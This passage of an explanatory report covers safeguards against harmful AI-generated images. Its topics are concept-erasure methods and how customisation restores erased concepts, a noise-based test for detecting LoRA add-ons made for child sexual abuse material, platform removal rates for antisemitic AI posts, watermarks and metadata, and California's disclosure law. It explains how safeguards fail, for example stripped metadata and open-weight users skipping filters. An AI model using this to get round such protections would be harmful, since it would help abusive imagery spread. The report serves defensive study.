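| Removal method | Basic test, before and after dog training | Adversarial test, before and after |
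|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Nobody in this experiment was trying to restore the guns. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test. With so few prompts, SHACE's small increases could be due to chance, but ESD's could not. The effect also depends on how the user customises the model. With a different training method, ResAlign's rates didn't change at all.

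SHACE is the researchers' own method. They found that some attention heads, the components that link words in the prompt to parts of the picture, hardly change during customisation. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes its changes elsewhere. Without this protection, the adversarial rate rose from 4% to 44%. With SHACE it rose by 6 percentage points, and with 30 randomly chosen heads protected it rose by 8 (from 34% to 42%). Protecting some heads therefore seems to make the removal last, while the choice of heads mattered mainly for how well the removal worked at first.

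Removed concepts can return even when a user asks for something else. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes a customised model that drew a car when asked for an aeroplane, even though the researchers had removed the concept of a car. With one method, the problem grew much worse as the researchers removed more concepts.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, guarantees protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the removed concept. Concept removal is therefore more reliable on a company's own servers, where users can't alter the weights. CivitAI, a site where people share image models, uses concept removal in its online generator.

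Concept removal is also poorly suited to hateful content, because many hateful pictures combine ordinary things that a model must still be able to depict. Cleaning the training data has a limited effect for the same reason. Removing the swastika would also prevent its religious and anti-Nazi uses.

### Testing a model without making pictures

Many people specialise an open model by adding a LoRA, a small file that changes its behaviour. CivitAI users trained hundreds of thousands of LoRAs in a single month, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. People usually find out what a LoRA does by generating pictures with it, which is slow and, for child sexual abuse material, illegal in the United States and elsewhere. Another method is urgently needed, as the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material received 67,000 reports about AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700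 in 2023.

In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues published a test that produces no images. It works in four steps:

1. Software feeds random noise into the base model with the add-on attached.
2. As the model processes the noise, the software records the activity of its internal layers at each step, but never converts the result into a picture.
3. It repeats this with fresh noise and averages the records, which gives a list of numbers describing how the add-on changes the model.
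4. A classifier compares that list with those of add-ons whose purpose is already known.

For *m* samples of noise and *T* steps, the average is:

signature = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/*T*) Σₜ *H*ⱼₜ

Here *H*ⱼₜ is the internal activity for noise sample *j* at step *t*. The random noise contains no prompt, so testers don't have to guess what a user might type.

A simpler approach is to train a classifier directly on the numbers in the add-on file. This can work, but the classifier may learn superficial habits of the people who make the files. Sexual add-ons on CivitAI tended to be larger, for example. When the researchers disguised such differences, a direct classifier's chance of ranking a sexual add-on above a harmless one fell from 92% to 83%, while the noise test's score didn't fall.

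The noise test identified all the tested add-ons made for child sexual abuse material, for each of three base models. The samples were small, with 18, 34 and 74 add-ons, so the true miss rate could still be up to about 15% for the model with 18 add-ons and up to 4% for the model with 74. The researchers never possessed these add-ons, which stayed under the control of organisations with legal authority to hold them.

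For two of the base models, the test wrongly flagged under 1% of add-ons made for non-sexual content. For the third, FLUX.1-dev, it flagged 4.2%, perhaps because computing and security limits allowed only four noise samples per add-on instead of 512. Even a 1% error rate would matter on a large site because, as with Sora 2's filters, false flags could greatly outnumber correct ones if few uploads were illegal. In this case, reviewers also couldn't settle the doubtful cases by generating pictures.

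The test also covers only add-ons trained directly on the forbidden material, so it may miss harmful abilities that appear when a user combines several add-ons. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that similar tests could reduce the human review needed for hate speech, but they haven't tried this. A hosting site can screen only the files that people upload to it.

### What social networks removed

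Once someone posts a hateful picture or song, the social network is the next place to stop it. CyberWell confirmed 307 antisemitic AI-generated posts on five platforms between January 2025 and February 2026. It found candidates with AI tools and keyword searches, and trained analysts checked each one against the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism and two categories of CyberWell's own. Of the confirmed posts, 98.4% dated from June 2025 or later.

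The posts had about 30.3 million views and 2.9 million likes, comments and shares. A few sources accounted for much of this. One Instagram user, who made fake news reports, produced 5.5% of the posts but attracted 18.6% of the views.

The most common theme, in 33.2% of the posts, was that Jews are greedy or obsessed with money. Hateful material about the Holocaust, which often mocked it rather than denying it outright, made up 21.5%. Calls for violence connected with current events made up 21.2%.

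CyberWell published removal rates as percentages. The counts below are calculated from them and match its overall rate.

| Platform | Posts | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 (88.2%) |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 (67%) |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 (28.1%) |
| X | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| All | 307 | 195 (63.5%) |

The overall removal rate is higher than the 52.5% that CyberWell found for antisemitic posts of all kinds in 2025, but this doesn't show that platforms are better at removing AI content, because the mix of platforms differed. X, which removes the smallest share of posts, supplied 37% of the earlier set but 8% of this one. If X had supplied 37% of the AI posts and each platform's removal rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 50%.

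Platforms removed about 52% of the posts that didn't openly support violence, compared with 87.3% of those that did. The posts that stayed up mostly relied on coded language, stereotypes, or disclaimers such as "satire".

These rates may overstate what the platforms would catch unaided. CyberWell is an official reporting partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube and sends them posts that break their rules, so some removals may have followed its reports. The sample also isn't random. It is mostly in English and includes only posts that analysts could identify as AI-generated, partly from labels, watermarks and captions. Convincing fakes without these were more likely to be missed. The dataset therefore can't show how common AI-generated posts of this kind are.

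### Marks in the file and in the picture

Provenance marking records that a file came from an AI generator, mainly in one of two ways. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. This metadata can record which tool made the picture and how someone later edited it. Google DeepMind's SynthID instead puts an invisible pattern into the picture itself.

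A watermark is more likely than metadata to survive when people copy a picture, because it is embedded in the pixels. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and many websites discard metadata when someone uploads a photo. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) describes C2PA metadata as "trivial to remove".

A simplified example shows how a watermark can be both invisible and detectable. Suppose a generator makes each of 40,000 pixels one unit brighter or darker according to a secret pattern, while the detail in the picture makes pixels vary by about 20 units. Nobody would notice the change. A detector that knows the pattern can reverse the sign of the darkened pixels and average all the results. The watermark then contributes 1, while the picture's own variation shrinks to about:

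20 / √40,000 = 0.1

If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the variation rises to 0.2, but the watermark is still five times that size, as long as the detector can line up the pattern. SynthID is more complicated, and heavy editing can damage any watermark.

NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini recognised Google's own images as AI-generated in all five tests after their watermarks, presumably the visible ones, had been removed. That is encouraging, but with only five tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

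Google now uses both methods. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026 and launched a public checker. The checker covers still images and audio but not video, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao are adding SynthID too.

People who run an open-weight model can skip the marking step as easily as the filter. So although a mark is good evidence that AI made or altered a picture, a missing mark is almost no evidence that the picture is real.

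### California's AI Transparency Act

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for checking whether their systems made a file. The disclosure must state the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

Not all companies complied at first. Journalists working with the digital rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Compliance Week reported that several platforms still had no detection tool.

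On 30 September, California rewrote much of the law, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The law originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, but now applies to any provider whose generator is publicly accessible in the state. The hidden mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, so viewers will often need a tool to tell that a picture is AI-generated.

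The new version also covers altered models. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the provider's model so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. But providers don't have to look for violations, and someone who downloads a model anonymously isn't identifiable. Duties for large online platforms and sites that host AI models begin in January 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Those duties could apply to some of the altered models that providers miss.

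### Why chatbots failed to recognise AI images

Many people will ask a chatbot instead of looking for a special checking tool. When the Brennan Center's researchers showed chatbots the fake election material from their tests, most chatbots misjudged it, even when they had made the images themselves. The researchers repeated the test after California's law took effect. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 5 October 2026) reports that the chatbots still did badly and that most don't look for the labels the law requires.

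A chatbot that can describe a picture can't necessarily read a hidden watermark in it, because that requires the right detector. The law requires each provider to offer a detection tool for its own content, but a chatbot may not run that tool during a conversation or check for another company's marks. In an earlier case, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both identified a fake picture of protesters in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as genuine, even though Gemini had made it, according to an analysis by the news agency AFP carried by RNZ (2025).

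Where no mark exists, a detector can look for statistical traces of AI generation, but how well it works depends on its training. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that one detector, trained on harmless pictures, gave safe AI images an average score of 87.6% and extremely harmful ones 79.9%. After further training on pictures from social media, the scores were 81.4% and 97.3%. The test contained only AI images, so the increase for harmful images might partly reflect a tendency to call any explicit picture fake, including real photographs.

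### Why a marked picture can still do harm

Marks are most useful against deception. A fake photograph of ballot stuffing loses much of its force if viewers learn that AI made it. Marks help less with a racist caricature, which does not depend on viewers believing it is a photograph, or with a fake nude, which can humiliate the person shown even if everyone knows it is fake. The European ban on nudification tools accordingly makes no exception for labelled images.

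CyberWell's analysts identified many of the posts in their dataset as AI-generated from signs that viewers could also see, such as platform labels and watermarks. The posts still had 30 million views. Some users kept the AI tool's watermark beside their own username to get credit for the content.

A mark can still help to prevent later abuse. If it identifies the generator and the time of creation, the company that runs the generator may be able to find the account responsible and work out which of its own checks failed. This isn't possible for a picture made with an open-weight model on a private computer.
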